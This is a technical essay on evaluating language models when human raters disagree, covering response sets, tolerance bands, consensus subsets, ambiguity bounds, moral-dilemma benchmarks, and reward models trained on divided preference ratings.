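The model assumes that all raters are equally prone to error on a given item and choose in the same way between options they accept, but people may well differ. A cautious moderator might choose "insult" whenever in doubt, while someone who jokes often might do the opposite.

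### Choosing an AI judge

Response sets matter when researchers use human votes to choose an AI judge. The table adapts an example by Guerdan and colleagues to the question of whether the reply is an insult. The judges' percentages show how often each judge gives a particular answer when asked repeatedly.

| | Human panel | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only "yes" | 40% | 0% | 40% |
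| Accepts only "no" | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Accepts both | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Vote if both seem reasonable | "no" | "yes" | "yes" |
| Total votes for "yes" | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Total who accept "yes" | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Total who accept "no" | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Judge A matches the human votes exactly, so it beats Judge B on any measure of distance between votes. Yet Judge B has the same response sets as the panel, while Judge A accepts "no" every time. (Guerdan and colleagues print 60% for how often Judge A accepts "no", but the response sets they list add up to 100%.) If a forum hides every reply that at least half of its raters could reasonably call an insult, it would hide this reply based on the panel's or Judge B's response sets but leave it up based on Judge A's.

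In the published version, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The usual method picks the judge that agrees best with forced choices. They found that this judge can perform up to 31% worse than the one their method selects. Performance here means how well a judge does a later job, such as filtering content or estimating how common a property is.

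The 31% is the largest shortfall they found, and it rests on human response sets that nobody collected. The datasets contained only votes, so the researchers simulated the rest. They assumed that a fixed share β of the raters who voted against a label such as "toxic" would also have accepted it. If a share v voted for the label, the share who accept it is

v + β(1 − v)

For the panel in the table, v is 0.40 and β is 10/60, which gives 0.50. The researchers varied β over the range they had measured in the models themselves, which was 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. The experiments therefore show how badly the usual method can fail if people are as ready as the models to accept a second answer. Nobody has yet measured whether they are. Guerdan and colleagues also defined good performance by response sets, which favors judges selected by response sets.

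The choice of method mattered less when β was small. In the earlier version, KL divergence, the best measure based on votes, selected judges nearly as good as those selected by response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on the majority label did worse even when β was small. In a separate simulation with artificial data, all the measures worked about equally well when people and judges tended to resolve their doubts in the same direction.

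Researchers who already have votes can correct them rather than start again. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to estimate how raters choose between acceptable options, and that the corrected votes worked almost as well as full response sets. Adding a "maybe" option can also save money. In the simulation, one rating per item with this option led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item without it. With many options, however, response sets take more effort, because a rater has to consider each option separately.

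Response sets also let evaluators score a model's single answer more leniently, by counting it as correct if enough raters accept it. This avoids penalising a defensible answer. But if nearly all raters accept every option, no model can fail the item, so it doesn't measure skill.

### Tolerance bands on rating scales

Researchers can be similarly lenient with rating scales by accepting any score close to the human average. In *SemEval-2026 Task 5*, a competition announced through the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), systems read a short story containing an ambiguous word and rate from 1 to 5 how plausible a given meaning of the word is. A rating counts as correct if it lies within one standard deviation of the average human rating. The standard deviation measures how widely the human ratings spread around their average.

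Gehring and Roth (2025) designed the stories in *AmbiStory* so that more than one meaning of a word can remain plausible. At least five people rated each combination of story and meaning. In one story, a man who has been saving for an anniversary tells his girlfriend that he will give her a ring, and the last sentence mentions buying jewellery. There, the meaning "a characteristic sound" for "ring" has an average rating of 1.

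The width of the band depends on how much the raters disagree. The table shows three invented items, with the standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of raters.

| Human ratings | Average | Accepted range | Whole-number ratings that pass | Random guesser's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 0.80–1.60 | 1 | 20% |
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 2.38–4.42 | 3, 4 | 40% |
| 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 1.21–4.79 | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |

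A random guesser is three times as likely to pass the third item as the first. Four of the third item's five raters would fail it because they answered 1 or 5, while a model would pass with a 2 or a 4, which no rater chose. If researchers calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of raters, as many statistics programs do, it rises to 2 and every rating from 1 to 5 passes.

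Careless ratings widen the band too. If five people all answer 1, only a 1 is correct. If one of them enters 5 by mistake, the average becomes 1.8, the standard deviation becomes 1.6, and a model can pass with a 1, 2 or 3. With a majority key, the only correct answer would still be 1.

This leniency affects much of the competition's data. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) reports that the ratings for 420 of the 930 test items have a standard deviation of at least 1. The accepted range on these items is at least two points wide, so it includes at least two of the five possible ratings, and a random guess is counted as correct at least 40% of the time.

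Wu and colleagues measured an average error of 0.96 points on these 420 disputed items and 0.77 on the others, which fits the earlier results on low agreement. But an error of 0.96 passes on all 420 items, while an error of 0.77 fails on any item with a standard deviation below 0.77. The rule can therefore hide a drop in accuracy or even make it look like an improvement.

The competition also reports the rank correlation between predicted and average human ratings, which has no such tolerance. The two measures give very different impressions of weak systems:

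| System | Rank correlation | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet with a simple regression | 0.11 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.13 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, with worked examples | 0.64 | 71% |
| GPT-4o, with explicit decision rules | 0.73 | 79% |

The first system's predictions are almost unrelated to the human ratings, yet it passes about half the items. A score of 79% therefore reflects less skill than it seems to. Researchers who use a tolerance band should also report how often a constant answer of 3 and a held-out rater's answers would each pass.

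### Questions of ability and questions of attitude

Researchers can exclude a disputed item from the accuracy score instead of making it easier to pass. This makes sense when the item asks for an attitude rather than an answer that could be right or wrong. Researchers can ask both kinds of question about Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory.

A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player can take the opaque box alone or take both.

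Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the opaque box receive an average of $990,000 and those who take both receive an average of $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends the choice with the best effects. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking both always yields $1,000 more, so this theory recommends taking both.

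In Newcomb's problem, the question "What does causal decision theory recommend?" has an agreed answer, and a model that says "one box" has made a mistake. But philosophers who fully understand the problem disagree about which theory is right, so researchers have no basis for marking a model's answer wrong when the question is "What should the player do?" They can still report the answer, check whether it stays the same when they reword the problem, and compare it with the answers of philosophers or the public.

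Combining ability and attitude questions in one score can rank a less able model above a more able one. Suppose a test has 50 questions of each kind, and the majority label counts as the correct answer to each attitude question. One model answers 45 ability questions correctly and agrees with the majority on 20 attitude questions, so it scores 65%. Another answers 40 ability questions correctly and agrees with the majority on 35 attitude questions, so it scores 75%. The second model scores higher because its views are more popular, even though it did worse on the ability questions.

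The ability questions also help interpret a model's answers to the attitude questions. A model may take one box because it misread the payoffs rather than because it favors evidential decision theory. Its choice is evidence of its attitude only if the model can also work out what each theory recommends.

Researchers cannot tell from the votes whether a question tests ability or attitude. People disagree about the Monty Hall problem, for example, even though it tests ability. Researchers have to sort questions by what would make an answer correct, ideally before they see any model's results, because afterwards they could reclassify the questions that a favoured model got wrong as matters of attitude.

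### Keeping only the agreed items

Sorting questions by their content takes expertise, so researchers often keep only the items on which raters agree, called a *consensus subset*. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, used both agreement and the confidence of language models. They had 22 models place 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* on a scale from left-wing to right-wing, or mark them as not political.

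Robinson and colleagues then drew 400 arguments that a group of 12 models confidently classified as political, 400 that the group confidently classified as not political, and 200 on which it was uncertain. Three people decided whether each of the 1,000 arguments was political. The researchers then took 100 arguments that the models had confidently classified as political and that all three people had also called political. Other raters saw pairs of these arguments and chose the more right-wing one.

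Agreement between people and models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.578 in the first stage. In the second stage, it was 0.86 between the human ranking and the best model's ranking. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to the format, because people find it easier to compare two things than to judge one in isolation. That may be right, but the second stage also asked a different question and left out every argument on which the models were unsure or the people disagreed. Isolating the effect of the format would require using both formats for the same question and arguments.

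Because models helped select the items, an argument that they confidently but wrongly classified as not political could also never reach the second stage. If researchers then test the same or similar models on the selected items, the test will miss some of the models' shared mistakes.

A consensus subset has a more reliable answer key, at least against random slips, and a low score on it is harder to blame on the raters. But the subset can be very small. Of the 400 commit messages that He and colleagues examined, only 34 (8.5%) got the same score from all six raters for how well they explained what had changed. If a judge is right about 80% of the time, the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way on 34 items, compared with 4 points on all 400.

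The number of raters also determines how strict a requirement of unanimity is. If a share p of the population would answer "yes", the chance that n randomly chosen raters all agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Raters | Unanimous on a 90/10 item | Unanimous on a 60/40 item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 28% |
| 6 | 53% | 5% |
| 9 | 39% | 1% |

With three raters, more than a quarter of the items that people split 60/40 on enter the consensus subset by luck. On 23% of those, the three raters unanimously chose the less popular answer. With nine raters, hardly any 60/40 items remain, but the subset also loses most of the 90/10 items, on which people largely agree. Requiring, for example, 85% agreement would keep more of the 90/10 items when panels are large, but contested items would still enter the subset when panels are small.

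Exclusion also changes what the test measures. A moderator has to deal with both obvious and borderline insults, and a model's accuracy on obvious insults may be a poor guide to how it handles borderline ones. Exclusion can also remove hard questions that have correct answers. Dropping every question people disagree on would remove the Monty Hall problem and the question about Philadelphia, which can both distinguish a knowledgeable model from one that repeats common mistakes.

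Reporting the excluded items separately is better than discarding them. Readers can then see how much of the original test the main score covers, and researchers can still study how models respond to the disputed items.

### Scoring disputed items both ways

If researchers need one result for the whole test, they can calculate *ambiguity bounds*. They first count every ambiguous item as wrong, then count every one as right, and report the interval between the two scores. With N items, of which a are ambiguous, and c correct answers on the rest, the interval runs from

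c / N to (c + a) / N

Suppose a test has 100 items, 20 of them ambiguous, and a model answers 72 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy is between 72% and 92%. The width of this interval equals the share of ambiguous items, so a test with a larger share gives a less precise result.

Excluding the 20 ambiguous items would give 72/80, or 90%. This figure is correct for the 80 clear items, but applying it to the whole test assumes the model would also be right on only 18 of the 20 ambiguous ones. If both answers to each ambiguous item are defensible, the model has made no mistakes on them, and its score on the whole test should be 92%.

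Two models can sometimes be compared even when their bounds overlap. If a second model answers 68 of the clear items correctly, its interval runs from 68% to 88% and overlaps most of the first model's. The ambiguous items are the same for both models, so wherever the two gave the same answer, they get the same credit, whatever the correct answer is. If they gave different answers on only three ambiguous items, those three can change the four-point gap by at most three points in either direction, so the first model is ahead by one to seven points.

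The result still depends on how researchers identify ambiguous items. Nakamura and colleagues, who developed bounds of this kind for studies that use labelled texts as data, propose using disagreement among language models as a sign of ambiguity. This method is practical for large collections of texts, but a text that all the models mislabel in the same way would count as clear. The bounds also don't account for sampling error or mistakes in the answer key for the clear items.

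More evidence about the ambiguous items can narrow the interval. Suppose response sets show that nearly all raters accept both answers on eight of the 20 items, so the model gets credit for these. Supplying a missing rule settles five more, and the model is right on three of them. It now has 72 + 8 + 3 = 83 correct answers, with seven items still unresolved, so its accuracy is between 83% and 90%.

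## Moral questions and preference ratings in tests of alignment

Tests of *alignment*, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people want and value, rely heavily on moral judgments and ratings of chatbot replies. People disagree about both so often that a test without the disputed items would miss much of what it is meant to measure.

### Moral dilemmas from an advice forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One user, for example, had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with replies in which other users gave a verdict and a reason.

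Models have trained on Reddit and tend to side with whoever tells the story. To reduce both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post in neutral terms, then asked it three times whether the rewritten version still looked like a post from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts for which it answered no every time. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma.

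Ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers measured

gap = |share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable"|

which for two answers is the total variation distance. The average gap was 0.25 for GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a panel that pooled the answers of all the models.

The gap depended strongly on *consensus*, the share of people who gave the more popular verdict. Models matched people well when consensus was above 90%, but near an even split the gap was about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. On these dilemmas, models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable" according to the first version of the paper (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, also found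 that five models were more lenient than people on 847 posts from the same forum.

### How much of the trend is arithmetic

A model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of 1 minus the consensus, so its gap rises from 0.05 when 95% of people agree to 0.45 when 55% do. A model that answers "acceptable" exactly half the time has a gap equal to the consensus minus 0.5, which shrinks as people disagree more.

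| Consensus | Always the majority verdict | Half and half | Perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The last column is for a model that draws 32 answers from the same population as the 32 human judgements. This model's gap is above zero only because two random samples rarely match exactly.

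Russo and colleagues divided the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size, with consensus from 50–60% up to 90–100%, so the averages in the table roughly apply to their data. The majority model's gap grows by 0.40 between the top and bottom rows. The GPT models' gap ended at 0.34, so it can't have grown by more than that. A tendency to give the majority verdict could therefore produce the whole trend, without any loss of moral skill on contested dilemmas.

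When people split almost evenly, the GPT models came closer to that split than the majority model would, so their answers varied a little. On a dilemma with 55% consensus, a gap of 0.34 means a model gave either the majority verdict 89% of the time or the other verdict 79%.

But the arithmetic doesn't explain the models' average gap. If the GPT models had a gap of 0.34 in the most contested group and 0.25 overall, they averaged about 0.23 in the other four groups. The majority model averages 0.20 in those groups, so the GPT models must sometimes have favoured the less popular verdict.

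At temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always repeats the same answer, GPT-4o-mini had an average gap of 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 0.41. A model that repeats one verdict per dilemma would average 0.25 if it always picked the majority's verdict, and more otherwise. If each model departed from the majority equally often at every level of consensus, these gaps would mean that GPT-4o-mini picked the less popular verdict on about 18% of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 32%. Picking the less popular verdict could be a sign of poor moral judgement on dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees, but it is very weak evidence of it when people split 55/45.

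Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models mentioned in their reasons, sorting them into 60 types, such as autonomy and honesty. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. They then drew sets of values that people often mention on a dilemma's topic and told the models to judge by them. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and for dilemmas near an even split it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. On 300 new dilemmas, the average gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

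When the split on a dilemma is nearly even, a model could also get a gap of 0.05 by dividing its answers exactly in half. But doing so on every dilemma would give an average gap of 0.25, so the values must have done more than make the answers random. The models could evidently produce a wider range of verdicts than they gave by default.

### The best achievable score on disputed anecdotes

A gap between models and people is easier to interpret if we know how well an ideal predictor would do. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) estimated this for older posts from the same forum. Its dataset has 32,766 anecdotes with more than 600,000 judgements. Users could blame the anecdote's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information.

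Their ideal predictor knows what share of the community would give each verdict, but not which votes people happened to cast. Nobody knows the true shares, so the estimate takes three steps:

1. Find the overall pattern of shares that best fits the vote counts of all the anecdotes.
2. Combine this pattern with the votes on one anecdote to get a range of plausible shares for it.
3. Calculate the ideal predictor's expected score over that range.

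In simulations, the estimated F1 was off by 0.6% for data like the paper's and by 3.1% for data with only three votes per anecdote. The table gives the results on the test anecdotes. F1 is averaged over the five verdicts, and a lower cross-entropy is better.

| | F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 0.707 | 0.742 |
| People | 0.490 | not measured |
| RoBERTa | 0.305 | 1.046 |
| RoBERTa trained on all the votes | 0.302 | 1.030 |

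A model can score higher than humans do, but even the ideal predictor falls 0.29 short of a perfect F1 because the community is divided. RoBERTa falls another 0.40 short of the ideal predictor, and disagreement does not explain that gap.

Models did much better on short comparisons, such as whether it is worse to ask a family to quieten a toddler in a library or to put parsley on a roommate's eggs. The best model had an F1 of 0.783, compared with 0.804 for people and 0.846 for the ideal predictor. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models struggled mainly with the long stories, rather than with basic ethical judgement. The models date from 2020, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap.

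The ceiling applies only to predicting a community's verdicts, which was the stated aim. The method also treats votes as independent, although forum users can read one another's replies before they answer.

### Firm answers where people hesitate

Models also give firm answers about who should receive a scarce organ. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scenarios from earlier experiments with people, each with one kidney and two patients. In a set of 14 scenarios where the patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, 17% of people's answers went against the most common choice, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the models' answers.

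These figures appear to compare each group with its own most common choice. Unlike most people, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, and consistently reversing the human choice in just one of 14 scenarios would put 7% of its answers against the human majority. The figures therefore measure how consistent each group's answers were, rather than how well the model's answers matched people's.

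Whether the models agreed with people depended on the scenario. When one patient was better on every count, usually more than 90% of people chose the same patient, and the models chose that patient too. In scenarios designed to divide people, most models often favoured the patient most people rejected. These models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people cared more about time spent waiting.

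A habit of siding with the majority cannot explain this result. But favouring the less popular patient is a mistake only if the choice is judged by public opinion, and a hospital might have good reasons to maximise years of life instead.

Dickerson and colleagues also let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option in almost all scenarios, but models hardly ever did. Other wordings of the option, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

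The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. Without the coin option, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. With the option, the models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the people's flips.

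Dickerson and colleagues take this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate. But some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients and not the person deciding. Suppose 30% of people flip a coin in every scenario. A model that also flips 30% of the time matches the population's rate exactly, yet 70% of its flips will be compared with answers from people who made a choice.

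Newer models show a similar pattern when they give everyday advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 scenarios with two possible courses of action and had ten people choose between them. They then asked 25 models for advice 20 times per scenario. Where people split evenly, a model still recommended the same action in more than 91% of its answers on average.

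Different companies' models also agreed with one another. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, on average at least 83% recommended the same action, even where people were divided. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the average would have been 62%. A user who consults a second chatbot is therefore unlikely to hear the other side. The researchers had instructed the models to commit to one action, so the results don't show how often the models would otherwise have presented both.

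The study separately tested scenarios on which at least eight of the ten people agreed, and checked only whether a model favored the same answer as the majority. Some of the strongest models favored the other answer in 15–20% of these scenarios. In one scenario, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to a panicking team. Nine of the ten people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. A split vote cannot explain this mismatch, but ten people may not represent the public and can give bad advice.

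Forcing a choice between two actions may create some of the disagreement. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two alternatives to each dilemma, one of them a compromise. Models agreed with people much more when people chose an alternative, usually the compromise, than when they chose one of the original actions.

### The effect of instruction tuning

One suspected cause of these firm answers is instruction tuning, the training that turns a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested this on 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, opinion surveys and ChaosNLI. The score for a prediction is

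S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform))

where "uniform" gives every option the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform one scores 0. (In practice, the researchers divided by the average uniform distance for the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.) The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and disappeared when the entropy of the human answers reached about 80% of its maximum, which is a split of about 76/24 on a question with two options. On more divided questions, tuning lowered the score.

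Any change that made predictions more confident would produce much of this trend. Moving a prediction from 50% to 90% brings it closer to a 95/5 split and further from a 55/45 split, even if the model learns nothing about the question. Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of narrower predictions from tuning's other effects statistically. They estimated that the narrowing subtracted 1.74 points and the other effects added 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better.

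Another weakness of the comparison is that training was not the only difference between the base and tuned models. The researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the possible answers, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. Each method suited its type of model, but the results reflect the change in method as well as the training. The tuned models did worse at predicting people's answers to divided questions, but the study did not test whether their moral advice got worse.

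### The same verdict for different reasons

Models may give the same verdict as most people but different reasons for it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people judge each of 500 items selected from ETHICS, an established set of moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items.

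For some kinds of item, people and models also selected the moral principles behind their verdict, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, from a list of ten. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles two respondents both selected, divided by the number at least one of them selected. If one selects harm and respect and the other selects harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is 1/3.

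| Average overlap in principles | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

The overlap between people and models is low, but the overlap between two people is only slightly higher. The middle column also includes four weaker open models. The leading models resembled one another far more than they resembled people, and far more than people resembled one another.

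Consistently different reasons are stronger evidence that people and models differ. People most often called excuses irrelevant to the duty (38% of reasons), while the leading models most often called them morally wrong (57%). In one item, a driver claims not to owe a toll because the car is stolen. All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong.

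Such a difference could matter in a new case. If the driver had borrowed the car, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but there would be no theft to condemn. Still, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, and the same is true of people.

### Why people prefer different replies

Chatbot developers also collect large numbers of preference ratings by showing raters two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual ratings in two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about the better reply on 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000. These figures leave out pairs on which all the ratings were ties or slight preferences.

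Three of the researchers read 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

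One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply had 356 words and the other 53, and a reader could reasonably prefer either. Disagreement over which reply is better may be faultless in the sense Kölbel describes. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command line, so each answered a different reading of the request.

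The researchers inferred these causes from the replies instead of asking the raters, and agreed with one another only moderately (alpha of 0.68 and 0.62). A rater who chose the longer reply may have done so for a reason other than its length. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose without having a preference, or form a weak one only because someone asks. Researchers should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

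### Reward models on split preferences

Developers use preference ratings to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. The common Bradley–Terry method turns the scores r of two replies into the probability that a rater prefers reply A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models had trained on every individual vote. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to write the kind of reply that one side prefers. Disagreement weakened the preference more in a reward model that had learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.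 The average difference was 1.22 for all disputed pairs and 1.34 for those on which raters had strong opposing preferences.

A single score per reply also hides the reason for a close result. If two replies have equal scores, every rater may find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer each. *Distributional* reward models avoid this by predicting a range of scores for each reply. In one version, a reply has an average score and a spread, and the difference between two replies' scores determines the predicted rating:

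- less than 0.5 points: a tie
- 0.5 to 1.5 points: a slight preference
- 1.5 points or more: a strong preference

Suppose two replies have the same average score, and the difference between their scores follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that 20% will call a tie, 23% will strongly prefer the first reply, and another 23% will strongly prefer the second.

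Zhang and colleagues used *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well reward models detect pairs that strongly divide raters. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen divided pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
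|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Best model with single scores | 0.494 | 0.489 |
| Best distributional model | 0.615 | 0.648 |

On HelpSteer2, the best distributional model beat the best single-score model by 0.16. On MultiPref, it led the Bradley–Terry model by 0.16 and the best single-score model by 0.12. The distributional models predicted the preferred reply about as accurately as the others. Still, an AUROC of 0.648 means the detector ranks a divided pair below an agreed one about 35% of the time, so it would be a crude filter for training data. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), a newer distributional model predicts several separate peaks more often where raters disagree more.

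### AI judges and the cost of a forced winner

AI judges have the same problem when they compare replies. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a judge given a widely used prompt picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agree on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagree | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Have strong opposing preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

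Naming a winner is legitimate if the test measures which reply most people prefer. But the judge's choices consistently favour certain policies. When one reply in a disputed MultiPref pair complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On unclear prompts, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that answered several readings of the question, and 6.94 to replies that asked what the user meant.

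The way a benchmark scores disputed prompts can affect published rankings. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. In six other cases, a model asked a clarifying question and lost in five of them. A model that refuses doubtful requests or asks for details therefore loses points for a policy that many people support.

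Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. A separate test, perhaps based on response sets, could then measure how the model handles doubtful requests.

### Matching opinion or choosing a policy

Whether a model should reproduce the spread of human answers depends on its task. If a researcher wants to know how a community would judge a dilemma, or to simulate a survey, the spread is the correct answer, and a model that predicts 95% for a 55/45 split has made a large error. Variety is also useful when people use a model repeatedly for creative work. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that sampling from several models, each trained on the preferences of a different group, preserves more of that variety.

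For a factual question, the right target is the best-supported answer, regardless of how people vote. Decisions about who gets a kidney or which requests a model should refuse need a consistent policy. If 60% of people would give a kidney to one patient and 40% to the other, a hospital system that sampled its answers in those proportions would treat identical cases differently by chance. A hospital may choose to decide close cases by lottery, but the lottery should then be an explicit rule that applies to all of them.

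Public opinion can be evidence for a policy, but it doesn't settle which policy is right. In the kidney scenarios, for instance, people's concern for waiting time may be a sign that the models give it too little weight. A test of whether a model follows a policy needs an answer key based on that policy, and the choice of policy has to be justified separately.

Advice to one person is harder to score. When people split 60/40 on a dilemma, a model that samples its verdict in those proportions matches the population, but each user hears only one side. A model that always gives the majority verdict informs users no better and pushes them all in the same direction. Taubenfeld and colleagues regard this uniform push as a risk when one model advises millions of people. But they do not recommend sampling advice from public opinion, and they consider the ideal response to real disagreement an open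 question.

A single reply can explain the main considerations on both sides of a dilemma. Russo and colleagues tried this by combining several sets of values into one explanation, and asked 100 people to compare these combined explanations with ordinary ones. Participants found the combined explanations distinctly more pluralistic and about as clear, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. When a dilemma has no agreed standard, this kind of reply is a better target than a fixed or random verdict. A test can check whether such a reply states the facts correctly and represents both sides fairly.

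For matters of style, the user's own opinion is the relevant one. If 60% of users want long replies and 40% want short ones, a chatbot that always writes long replies suits 60% of them, while one that randomly writes long replies 60% of the time and short ones 40% of the time suits 52%. A chatbot that knows each user's preference could suit everyone, and briefly asking the user may be worth the delay if the choice matters.

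If a developer has to choose one style for all users, the strength of users' preferences matters too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy is the one with the highest average reward across types of user. Suppose that, compared with short replies, long ones raise the reward by 1 point for 60% of users and lower it by 2 points for the other 40%. The average change is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so under those conditions the developer should choose short replies, although most users prefer long ones. Calculating this average may require knowing which type of user gave each rating, and preference datasets often lack that information.
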